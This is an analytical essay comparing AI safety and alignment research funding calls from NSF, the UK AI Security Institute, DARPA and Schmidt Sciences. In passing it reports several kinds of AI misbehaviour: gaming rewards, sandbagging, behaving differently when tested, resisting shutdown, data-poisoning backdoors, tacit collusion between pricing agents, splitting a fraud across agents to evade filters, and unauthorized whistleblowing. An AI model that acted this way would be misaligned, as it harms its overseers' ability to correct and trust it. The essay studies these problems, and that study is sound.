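The 2023 text allows a partial answer, because NSF accepted empirical definitions of safety. The developer of a pharmacy chatbot could require that it exceed the maximum dose in its recommendations in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 30,000 independent, realistic conversations without such an error would support the claim that the chatbot meets this requirement, if pharmacists or a reliable program checked every one. The developer could then add requirements for other known harms. A chatbot that met them all would be safe in those respects, which is useful, but people usually mean more than that by a safe chatbot.

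The 2025 meeting was partly an attempt to deal with this problem. Its organizer, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, brought the programme's investigators together with specialists in language models and machine-learning theory. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) accepts the objection's premise that safety is "less well-defined" for chatbots than for robots, and that its meaning depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could cause a serious fall in the home of a person who needs assistance.

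The participants responded by making the definition itself a subject of research. They grouped the existing meanings of safety by whether each concerns the state of the system, its adversaries or its users. They called for specification languages that could combine absolute rules with statistical ones, and perhaps express abstract properties such as whether people feel safe. Specialists in human–AI interaction would find out which guarantees people need in each setting, and language models might help elicit the requirements.

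They also discussed controls around the model, which don't require specifying everything it might say. Software can check a system's inputs, outputs and actions while the system runs. For instance, the pharmacy could block any order above a set quantity, whatever the chatbot had told the customer. Permitted orders are much easier to specify than safe conversations. But such monitors often have no way to determine the right answer at the time. The participants left open whether anyone could guarantee that agents using outside tools would act safely.

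One of the workshop's four discussion groups covered adversaries, which NSF had excluded in 2023. Excluding them makes sense for a braking car, where sabotage is rare and looks different from normal driving. But chatbot users can type whatever they like, and people trying to get around the safeguards use the same text box as everyone else. A test without such attempts would omit part of the chatbot's normal environment.

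## Safety as the alignment of advanced systems

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in July 2025, deals with systems whose correct behaviour nobody can fully specify. It focuses mainly on capable systems that act against people's intentions. A misaligned system may have every ability its makers wanted but use them for something else, whereas a self-braking car that fails to detect a pedestrian lacks an ability its makers wanted it to have.

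UK AISI's broad description of alignment covers any unintended or harmful behaviour and includes keeping systems under human oversight. The institute believes today's methods for training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for future systems.

One reason is that developers depend on human judges. A model produces several answers, people say which they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the project's research agenda, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Training then rewards code that looks right. If the judges always miss a certain security hole, a model that leaves it open earns as much reward as one that closes it, and may earn more if its code is shorter. The problem grows as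 models improve, because more of their work is too hard for the judges to assess.

### Control and alignment

To be in scope, a project had to address one of two questions. The first, which UK AISI labelled "AI control", is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them. The second, labelled "AI alignment", is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

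Suppose a company is worried that its coding agent might plant a backdoor in its software. It could limit what the agent can change, use a second program to monitor the agent's work, and ask a person to review anything suspicious. These are control measures, which could prevent the harm even if the agent tried to cause it. Alignment researchers would try to produce an agent that never makes the attempt, even when nobody is watching.

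UK AISI values control partly because researchers can test it on current models without first making a fundamental breakthrough. But control probably becomes harder as systems improve, because more capable systems would be better at evading the people and programs that check them.

Both questions are narrower than the project's own description of alignment. The email assistant that deleted unread messages was misaligned, but it posed little threat to collective security, a term the institute didn't define. A researcher studying the assistant would have to argue that the same fault could be dangerous in a more powerful system.

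### An agenda sorted by discipline

UK AISI wanted to attract people who had never worked on alignment, so *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* sorts its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It starts with information theory, but a psychologist could go straight to the questions on cognitive science.

Other disciplines approach the problem differently. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training shapes behaviour in new settings, where a model that did well in training may act unsafely. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* covers agents that learn from rewards. These agents might exploit a flaw in the reward, or hide an ability during training so that their developers don't remove it. One of UK AISI's more empirical requests was for benchmarks for systems that help with AI research. These would include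 tasks such as giving research advice, where no single answer is verifiably correct.

The institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It warned that the amount of detail on each area mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on. Many of the questions concern debate, a method that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped develop. Applicants could propose work on problems outside the agenda, but those who shared the institute's interests had much more to build on.

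Universities, non-profits and companies based in any country could apply if they passed background checks. Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in computing credits for the project as a whole, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025).

UK AI Security Institute reviewers judged the first, short applications on five criteria:

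- **Relevance:** the research fits the project's objectives and addresses a well-defined problem.
- **Feasibility:** the plan is realistic for the time and budget.
- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- **Actionability:** it has tangible outputs and a route to practical use or influence.
- **Team and resources:** the researchers have the expertise to deliver, and their budget is reasonable.

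The actionability criterion fits poorly with the more theoretical research on the agenda. In one area, the institute said it would welcome a "galactic algorithm", which works in theory but is far too slow to use. Such a result could still count as a tangible output, because the institute explicitly asked for it in the agenda, but it would be harder to show how it meets the needs of industry or regulators, which reviewers were also supposed to consider. The institute paid grants monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, which also suits experiments better than attempts at proofs.

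### Whether a weaker judge can check a stronger system

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Factoring a very long number could take a computer years, but multiplying the factors to check them takes only a moment. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* applies this idea to scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves.

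In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one system reports that a company's 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000, but the judge has time to read only one receipt. A second system, which earns a reward for exposing errors, says that the total is wrong. The first system must give a subtotal for each half of the receipts. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to £50,000, and the challenger picks the half it believes is wrong. They repeat the process with that half. After ten rounds, only one receipt is in dispute, and the judge reads it.

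If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong in every round, so a challenger that can find it will win. If the total is right, an honest first system can give correct subtotals throughout, and the challenger will end up disputing a receipt that was reported correctly. A million receipts would take only 20 rounds.

Most arguments are harder to divide. In OpenAI's human experiments around 2020, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or making arguments with flaws that were hard to find. If an argument has 1,024 steps and neither debater can find the one false step, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the argument fails. A judge who checked one step at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

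Researchers including Irving proposed a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, in 2025 to handle such cases. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and the prover decides which to examine further. The researchers proved that when both systems play their best strategies, the prover's claims are correct most of the time.

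The proof depends on conditions that real systems may not meet. The conclusion has to be stable, meaning that one small error can't overturn it, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor. The proof that a good enough estimator exists also relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a thousand steps for a problem of size 10, but more than 10³⁰ for one of size 100.

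UK AISI invited applicants to relax these conditions or show that they are necessary. It also welcomed negative results, such as a proof that a weaker checker cannot guarantee safety on some task people would like AI to do. Developers could then avoid relying on a weak checker for that task.

The theory also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, which is difficult to confirm in practice. Suppose an AI system gives a judge five pieces of evidence that a bridge design is sound, and each is twice as likely to turn up if the design is sound than if it is flawed. A judge who started at even odds and treated the five as independent would reach odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and be 97% sure. If all five came from the same simulation, they should count as one piece of evidence, and the judge should be only 67% sure. A system optimized for approval could therefore present the same evidence in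 several forms to make the judge more confident.

### The errors of human judges

In the cognitive science part of its agenda, UK AISI assumes that each output has a true quality, even if it isn't immediately obvious, and that the model knows more about the task than the people rating it. Researchers have to find a way to train a good model from these imperfect ratings.

Asking more people helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If 11 raters each identify the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if they all get the same 30% of cases wrong, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many people vote. The institute expects real errors to be highly correlated. Training a model on those errors could then teach it which kinds of answers fool people.

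The agenda suggests several experiments that might reduce such errors. Researchers could give more weight to confident raters, or let raters discuss an answer before scoring it. They could test whether raters do better when they can question the model. They could also give raters a weaker AI assistant and see whether the raters ignore its advice or follow it too readily. Some of these remedies have drawbacks. For instance, spending more time on each rating might improve it, but would leave developers with fewer ratings to train on.

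Other proposed experiments would test the theory itself. When the agenda appeared, nobody had tried prover-estimator debate in practice, and UK AISI wanted researchers to run it with human participants. It also suggested making small changes to the inputs to see whether the outcome changes, which would test the stability that the proof assumes. Psychologists could run these experiments without an AI system, and the work would still count as alignment research.

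### Growth and an uncertain future

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the six partners that joined as the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase.

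OpenAI does its own alignment research, but Mia Glaese, one of its vice-presidents, said in the UK government announcement that no organization could solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams needed to test different assumptions. This is a good reason for a company to pay for outside research, since its own staff are more likely to share its assumptions about how to build AI.

The UK government also had an economic reason. It described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to the adoption of AI, and said that solving alignment would remove that barrier. This argument has the same weakness as the one about acceptance in NSF's fairness calls, since people may trust an untrustworthy system.

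In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants and promised a second round that summer. By August, it had changed the project's website, without giving a reason, to say that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

One possible explanation is that the team was breaking up. In June 2026, Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team announced a new non-profit, Resolution, with researchers from the alignment organization Timaeus. They hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, far more than the Alignment Project's whole fund. Resolution plans to do most of its research itself, though it may give grants later. If most work on this agenda moves there, outside mathematicians and psychologists with good ideas will no longer have an open grant competition designed to attract them.

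UK AISI's *Grants* also describes the Challenge Fund, which supports research on AI safety and security more broadly. The fund offers up to £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum, and is open to universities and non-profits but not companies.

### When many owners' agents interact

The same summer, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and their partners argued that aligning individual models is not enough. Their multi-agent call, which drew on three recent papers, opened in June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* set an application deadline of 8 August, with decisions due that autumn. Projects could last one or two years and receive up to $1 million.

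AI agents that each behave acceptably could cause harm together. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner lets an AI agent set the price. Petrol costs the stations £1.30 a litre. Drivers buy 10,000 litres a day from whichever station is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal. Both agents charge £1.42, so each station makes 12p a litre, or £600 a day.

An agent that cut its price to £1.40 would win every customer and earn at a rate of £1,000 a day until its rival matched the cut. The rival checks prices every minute and matches any cut, so the first station would gain about 28p before both were earning only £500 a day. Neither agent has a reason to go first, so drivers keep paying £1.42, although real competition might have brought the price close to £1.30.

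The agents have in effect colluded without exchanging a message. Each is doing what its owner wants, so either agent would pass an alignment test. An investigator would find the fault only by looking at how the two respond to each other. A regulator could also limit each station to one price change a day. An agent that cut its price would then gain £400 before its rival responded, which would make cutting more tempting, although a patient agent might still hold its price.

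Agents could also split up a harmful task. A fraudster might ask one agent to write a polite message from a bank, another to find customers' addresses and a third to design a login page. Each request could pass a safety filter that would block the whole plan.

In the call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners divided the research into four clusters:

| Cluster | What the funders wanted | Example |
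|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Realistic, repeatable settings in which many agents interact over long periods | A simulated market where agents have tools, memory and budgets |
| The science of agent networks | Ways to predict how a group's abilities and failures depend on its size, members and connections | Measuring whether an attack on one agent spreads to the others |
| Agent infrastructure | Tests and improvements of existing systems for identity, reputation and commitments | An identity check that still works after someone copies an agent |
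| Oversight and control | Ways to detect, trace and stop harmful group behaviour | Finding hidden coordination when only some of the messages are visible |

The funders stressed the need for testbeds, because researchers who study different artificial worlds can't easily compare their results. They also excluded toy systems, so the petrol stations would be too simple unless the applicants had a credible way to extend the findings to advanced agents with tools and lasting memory.

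The funders excluded research on the alignment, interpretability, robustness and oversight of single agents. They also excluded solutions that depend on one party governing every agent, since nobody has that power in a market with many owners. Research on inequality between people with stronger and weaker agents was out of scope, as was research on using AI to help people cooperate. The funders also excluded work intended mainly to make agents more capable, even if the applicants added a safety analysis afterwards.

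The objection is right that if alignment means doing what an owner intends, aligned agents can still harm everyone else, as in the example of the drivers. But this is no reason to stop work on single agents, because an agent that disobeys its owner could do more damage in a network, where it could manipulate other agents. The funders said they excluded some topics because other programmes were already pursuing them. One of their own research directions is to extend AI control from single agents to groups.

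They also accepted that most groups of agents today have a single owner. Google DeepMind expects millions of agents from different organizations to interact soon, and points out that most safety evaluations test models in isolation. The case for the multi-agent call therefore depends partly on a forecast, as does the case for the Alignment Project.

### Too vague or too distant to fund

The objection that a chatbot has no agreed specification applies to alignment as a whole, because "acting as we intend" may not describe any definite behaviour. If it doesn't, funders would struggle to tell a successful project from a failed one. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, an adviser to the Alignment Project, accepts part of this objection. UK AISI quotes him on the project's website as saying that the goals may be simple to state, but that making them concrete still takes a great deal of research.

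The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit whose founders include cryptographers, replies that other fields have made vague ideas precise. "Secure" encryption once meant little more than a code that nobody had broken. Cryptographers now have exact definitions. Under one, encryption is secure if an attacker with limited computing power who sees an encrypted message can do hardly better than chance at guessing which of two possible messages it contains.

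The complexity theory agenda includes a similar attempt to define honesty. Existing theorems about prover-estimator debate guarantee nothing when a problem has no perfect answer, so UK AISI wanted a weaker guarantee that the system would give its real best guess. It first suggested that no small checking program should do much better than chance at telling correct runs of the underlying computation from incorrect ones. If such a program could spot the errors, the system had probably failed to use available information.

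This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can define any part of alignment, but it is less convincing for alignment as a whole, because encryption has a narrow purpose while "collective security" depends on what happens to people and institutions. Researchers might also produce an exact definition that leaves out what matters, as the specification for a sorting program did when it allowed an empty list. Even so, the lack of clear definitions is a reason to pay for work on them, provided funders judge early projects by whether the definitions improve.

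One objection to the project is that it looks too far ahead, to future models "more powerful than any we have today". Nobody can test a remedy on a system that doesn't exist, and the money could instead help people whom unfair software is already harming.

UK AISI says small-scale experiments have already shown signs that advanced AI could act unpredictably or actively undermine its intended objectives, but it did not describe the experiments on the project's website. The multi-agent call cites more specific research, including 2026 work by Agrawal and colleagues on agents coordinating to resist modification or shutdown. Small experiments are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use or how much harm it would do, but researchers can use them to test remedies now.

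The problem of weak judges is even more immediate. People already ask models for code they can't fully check, and Resolution notes that AI models have begun to make progress in research mathematics, for example by disproving a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. A method that helps people judge such work would be useful even if no system ever tried to deceive them.

Governments have also started to treat the subject as urgent. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described the launch, which came a week after the White House called for similar funding, as another endorsement of the problem's legitimacy. Official support shows that the concern has spread beyond specialists, but it doesn't show when dangerous systems will arrive.

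Resolution thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. Its founders' forecast warrants some caution because they were raising money to prepare for this. If they are right, the problem the Alignment Project studies is not too distant, but its theoretical research may be too slow to produce proofs by the time developers need them.

Resolution proposes using AI to speed up the research. It admits this may not work in time, because models make mistakes, and these are hardest to catch in work that depends on judgement. Its researchers would have to check alignment research produced by systems that may know more than they do.

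## Safety as reliable performance in national security use

DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026 with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The program covers several of the same problems as the Alignment Project. Its intended users are military and intelligence staff, who need AI that they can understand, direct and defend against attack. The program is meant to prevent AI systems from departing from their operator's intent or breaking down under enemy pressure. DARPA wants evidence strong enough for officials to decide whether to deploy a system.

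### Why companies might leave these problems alone

In national security work, an AI system may have to act faster than people can supervise it, connect securely to old equipment and meet strict certification standards, in situations where a mistake could kill someone. These requirements are unusual, and they are the basis for DARPA's argument that industry neglects such problems.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that competition makes it hard for AI companies to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to alignment research, because their valuations depend on visible signs that their models are better than their rivals'. But CNAS points out that companies also have a commercial incentive to do this research, because customers won't give much responsibility to systems they can't trust.

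DARPA's argument is therefore stronger for some of its challenges than for others. Few civilian customers need an agent that can work across several levels of classified data without mixing them up, but almost any customer would want one that stops to ask when it is unsure.

DARPA decided on the challenges at a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models), chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA says the participants reached a consensus. It also drew on the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for the programme, and on conversations with the people who wrote the plan.

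Universities will lead every project, but DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers. DARPA consulted universities after it had published the challenges. *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request for information, asked each university to rank the three research areas by interest and received nearly 130 responses.

### Understanding and defending a system

The first report has three "thrusts", interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with five challenges in each.

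One interpretability challenge is failures that emerge slowly. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 1,000-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a military base, and after three weeks the base runs out of a spare part. The cause might be an email that the agent misread on the second day.

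DARPA wants ways to trace such a failure without access to the model's internal workings. Investigators might rerun the three weeks in simulation with the email corrected to see whether the shortage disappears. This would be better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which could be fluent but wrong. DARPA warns that such automated explanations can lead people to trust a system too much.

The robustness thrust includes the attacks that NSF left out of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. For example, an enemy might plant files in a model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. DARPA says a small, constant number of files can be enough, however large the dataset is. If 200 files were enough, they would make up 1 in 50,000 of a set of 10 million files, but only 1 in 50 million of a set of 10 billion. A reviewer who read 10,000 random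 files from the larger set would have about a 0.02% chance of finding one of them.

DARPA assumes that nobody can guarantee clean data. It asks for training methods that limit the influence of suspect files, and for tests that detect a backdoor from the model's behaviour. Detecting backdoors this way is difficult. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained backdoors into models, which then passed standard safety evaluations.

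Another robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning from live data, since an enemy could use that data to corrupt them gradually. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of such learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. A team that thought military systems shouldn't learn in the field would have to dispute the challenge's premise. The programme as a whole also leans towards deployment, since its stated hypothesis is that this research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies.

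### Control as carrying out the operator's intent

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This definition covers both control and alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute treated as separate questions. A researcher who trains models to follow their users' intentions would therefore be working on control for DARPA but alignment for the Institute.

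The first control challenge draws directly on alignment research. It includes goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal because that goal and the right one led to the same behaviour in training. CNAS gives the example of an agent that learned to run obstacle courses to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end.

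DARPA describes goal misgeneralization slightly differently, as a learned capability that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. This sounds more like a robustness problem. In the coin experiment, the agent's capability didn't fail, since it could still run the course perfectly well. The distinction affects the remedy, because extra navigation training would help an agent that navigates poorly find the coin, but would only help an agent with the wrong goal reach the wrong place faster. CNAS makes the same point about a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets.

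DARPA calls these "failures of intent", and its main proposed remedy is a model that recognizes the limits of its competence and asks for guidance when the stakes are high. This could prevent many accidents, but it would be less effective for an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal, because that agent may never register any uncertainty.

Alignment research also appears under the heading of "mission assurance", meaning justified confidence that a system will do its job in the field. DARPA wants evaluations that predict an agent's real performance and contribute to an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use. One obstacle is that a capable agent may recognize a test and behave differently. CNAS reports that in some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was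 being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. DARPA asks for tests for deception and for goals that drift over time, two long-standing concerns of alignment researchers.

Some people interested in alignment have welcomed the programme for these reasons. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, called it a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

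### What changes when the operator sets the standard

Developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS argues that these aims transfer badly to national security, where a system may have to withhold information from a user without clearance, help to deceive an enemy or support the use of force. The right behaviour depends on who is asking and what they have authority to do, so the system might have to answer one analyst's question and refuse the same question from another.

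The standard also affects what counts as misalignment. CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing as one example. Suppose a model that processes military contracts finds what looks like fraud and emails a newspaper. The model has failed by its operator's standard, and it might also have misread the contracts. But if the fraud was real, taxpayers could be glad that the model reported it.

Developers and operators may disagree too. According to CNAS, a confrontation between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 arose partly because they disagreed about how to handle reliability and alignment in military use. A standard based on the operator's intent favours the Pentagon in such a dispute.

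It is also narrower than the Pentagon's own definition of alignment. A lexicon from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, quoted by CNAS, defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values". A system could carry out one officer's intent exactly and still act against the values of nearly everyone else. The office is one of AI Forge's government sponsors, according to GovSignals.

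### The second cycle

DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months, and the second set appeared before the end of October 2026. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the forum's home page, lists nine questions in place of the original 15 challenges and adds a fourth thrust, assurance.

| Thrust | First report | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of model behaviour; failures over long tasks; automated explanation; agents; evaluating AI for science | Predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
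| Control | Steerability; provenance of components; containment; intervention during use; predictive evaluation | Enforcing authorized bounds; checking steerability as objectives and conditions change; controlling AI that does its own research |
| Adversarial robustness | Compromised training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Preserving the mission against adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available through disruption |
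| Assurance | No separate thrust | Verifying scientific results beyond human expertise; keeping mission assurance valid over time |

Most of the assurance thrust comes from the first report, which treated the evaluation of scientific results as part of interpretability and mission assurance as part of control. In the second cycle, DARPA's main addition is to ask how officials could justify continuing to trust a system over time. For example, the army might test a translation system on radio messages in one dialect and approve it in March. If by September the unit using it has moved to another region and the supplier has updated the model, the evidence from March may no longer apply.

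The control questions now refer to authority as well as steerability. This change could be important because operators sometimes intend things they have no authority to order. A system that enforced authorized bounds might then have to refuse its operator. The published questions don't specify who would set the bounds.

The forum selects projects much faster than a typical NSF competition does. Each university could submit one five-page abstract in the first cycle, and a governing council invited selected teams to a "Pitch Day". Projects last 12 months, with a cap of $1.5 million in the first cycle. A year is better suited to developing a new benchmark than to the foundational work on models that DARPA also wants. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, but teams should release their results under open licences.

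After the first cycle closed, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. It later gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule. It also used a new name for the standards centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### People who are not the operator

A military system, like the petrol stations' pricing agents, can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm other people. For example, if an officer orders an AI system to jam every radio signal in a valley and it does so reliably, the local ambulance service loses contact with its crews.

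Khlaaf and Myers West made a general version of this objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), before AI Forge began. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They argue that safety engineering defines safety as protecting human lives, the environment and critical assets from a system's effects, including those it has when working as intended, and that alignment research replaces this with the question of whether a system has the right intentions.

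Khlaaf and Myers West also object that technologists are deciding how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A limit like this protects people who live near a power station whatever its operator intends, and Khlaaf and Myers West think democratic institutions should set one for AI. DARPA asks for ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures but doesn't say how much risk would be too much.

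Reliable control prevents many harms to third parties and makes it possible to enforce rules against the remaining harms. In 2003, Patriot missile systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people their operators did not intend to harm. Civilians die from similar errors when a system misidentifies a building. *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, an article on the national security website The Cipher Brief, argues that accurate and reliable AI reduces such errors, and that engineers must build military AI to follow the law of armed conflict.

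On this view, the operator's intent already has legal limits. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines military alignment as consistency with commanders' goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement. An aligned system has to stay within lawful orders and avoid harming civilians. An army must be able to control its systems to hold them to these limits.

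This reply is convincing for accidents but weaker when the operator orders the harm or accepts it as a side effect. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, but a system that reliably carries out its operator's intent would follow it unless someone had built in a refusal and tested it. None of DARPA's 15 original challenges requires a measure of civilian harm or of compliance with the law of armed conflict.

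Such measures are feasible. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) introduces a benchmark for language models that make military decisions. The benchmark's standards come from the legal rules on targeting and from a US military concept that sets thresholds for acceptable civilian casualties. A university could include a similar benchmark in a proposal to AI Forge as part of mission assurance, but a proposal could also meet the challenge by showing only that a system completes its missions.

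Third parties would also need someone outside the chain of command to see the evidence. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter by the US National Security Commission on AI, stressed that Congress and the public should be able to see that the government can correct critical flaws and hold people accountable for misuse. DARPA also promises "justified confidence", but to the decision-makers who deploy AI. It wants systems to keep detailed records, which could help an investigator find out who ordered the jamming in the valley, if the military let the investigator read them.

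## Do the calls define one subject or several?

The calls might each cover part of one large problem, as heart and cancer charities each fund part of medical research, or they might address separate problems that happen to share a vocabulary. Comparing labels can't settle this, because funders use the same words for different research and different words for similar research. A more useful test is whether research funded under one call would help prevent the failures described in another.

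### How Schmidt Sciences uses "trustworthy"

The NSF and Amazon calls use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that people can accept because its developers have shown that it is fair. Schmidt Sciences gave the same label to a 2026 programme that is mostly about misalignment. The programme invited proposals for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI.

The scope comes from a Schmidt Sciences research agenda. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* compares AI development to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour emerges. Misalignment can then arise through misspecification, when the stated objective fails to capture what people want. For example, a company might reward a delivery robot for recording deliveries instead of making them.

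It can also arise through underspecification, when several solutions fit the training data equally well and the model learns one that fails elsewhere. Suppose that all the fraudulent claims in an insurer's training data, and none of the honest ones, came from one region. A model could get a perfect score on this data by learning to recognize either fraud or the region. If it learned to recognize the region, it would wrongly flag honest claims from there.

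The programme has three aims:

- to explain and forecast why models learn goals that fail under pressure or in new conditions
- to develop tests that predict behaviour in use, and interventions that change what a model learns as well as what it says
- to oversee systems that outperform their supervisors, and to reduce the risks that arise when agents interact

Schmidt Sciences defines a "goal" by behaviour, as whatever a system reliably steers towards across contexts. Researchers therefore don't have to show that a model wants anything. One of their tasks is to find out when "goal" is a useful description.

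The philanthropy calls misalignment a "unifying lens" but says its agenda also covers other failures. Some of the agenda's questions, such as how to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a finite test set, would have suited NSF's 2023 call on learning-enabled systems. But the agenda excludes research on fairness, accountability and bias unless the work is tied to its questions. A team could probably study why the insurer's model learned to detect the region instead of the fraud. Only measuring how often the insurer wrongly refused people from each region would be out of scope, although such work is close to the centre of what NSF and Amazon meant by trustworthy AI.

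Projects that deal only with interpretability are out of scope for a more practical reason. Schmidt Sciences has a separate pilot programme for them. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million under that programme. Schmidt Sciences doesn't direct fairness researchers to a similar alternative.

Schmidt Sciences has also called similar work "safety science". Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing language models so that they are less likely to cause harm, make errors or be open to misuse. A researcher could reasonably have described the same project as safety science in 2025 and as trustworthy AI in 2026.

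### Control and assurance

"Control" is just as ambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute uses it to mean preventing harmful actions, DARPA uses it to mean carrying out human intent, and Schmidt Sciences uses it in both senses. Schmidt Sciences wants "deployment-time control" that would let weaker supervisors check or limit stronger models, but it also wants interventions that "control what AI systems learn", which is closer to alignment. If a team says it has improved control, readers can't tell whether it has built a better monitor or a more obedient model.

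"Assurance" is more consistent because it always means evidence for a claim, though the claims differ. NSF's claims concerned safety, while DARPA's mission assurance concerns whether a system will do its job, which in war may include hurting someone. Schmidt Sciences asks what evidence would justify relying on a test in a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of research on safety cases, leaves out work on AI ethics that has no clear link to them. A bank could still write a safety case to show that its lending software was fair, so researchers studying very different failures could share this method.

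### What researchers mean by the same words

In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) of CSET measured how closely the vocabulary of policy matched that of research. They took most of their 13 terms from the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They dropped "valid" and "accurate", which could apply to almost any AI paper, and added "trust".

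They then searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021. About 14% contained at least one of the terms. To find out what the terms meant in context, they reviewed the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each one, 650 in all.

| Term | Use in the 50 most cited papers |
|---|---|
| Safety | About half concerned the safety of AI systems; the rest used AI to make something else safer, such as a building site |
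| Reliability | More than half concerned the reliability of AI; about a third concerned other things, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds meant a technical part of an algorithm; the rest meant racial or gender bias, or ways to address bias |
| Trust | 40 of the 50 also used another of the terms, especially privacy, security or explainability |

If these papers were typical, a funder who counted "safety" papers to see how much work already existed would get about twice the true number. However, the samples were small, and highly cited papers are not a random sample. Even with 50 papers chosen at random, an estimate of one half would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

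In a later study, *Trust Issues*, the same researchers (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared these papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that the definitions differed but did not substantially conflict. The papers and policy documents differed far more in emphasis. Accountability was among the most common terms in the policy documents, but in 2021 only 276 papers mentioned it, while 14,812 mentioned reliability.

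This is some evidence that the calls belong to one subject. But principles are easier to agree on than grants, because a government can endorse both fairness and robustness in the same document, while a reviewer who can fund only one project has to choose. The papers also predate the wide use of chatbots, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

A second CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust*, grouped papers by their citations instead of their words. It identified 18 clusters of research relevant to trustworthy AI, on topics as different as algorithmic fairness, adversarial attacks and robotics. Most papers dealt with only part of the idea or one application. A researcher could therefore spend a career on trustworthy AI without needing most of what others publish under that name.

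### Should AI safety include every harm?

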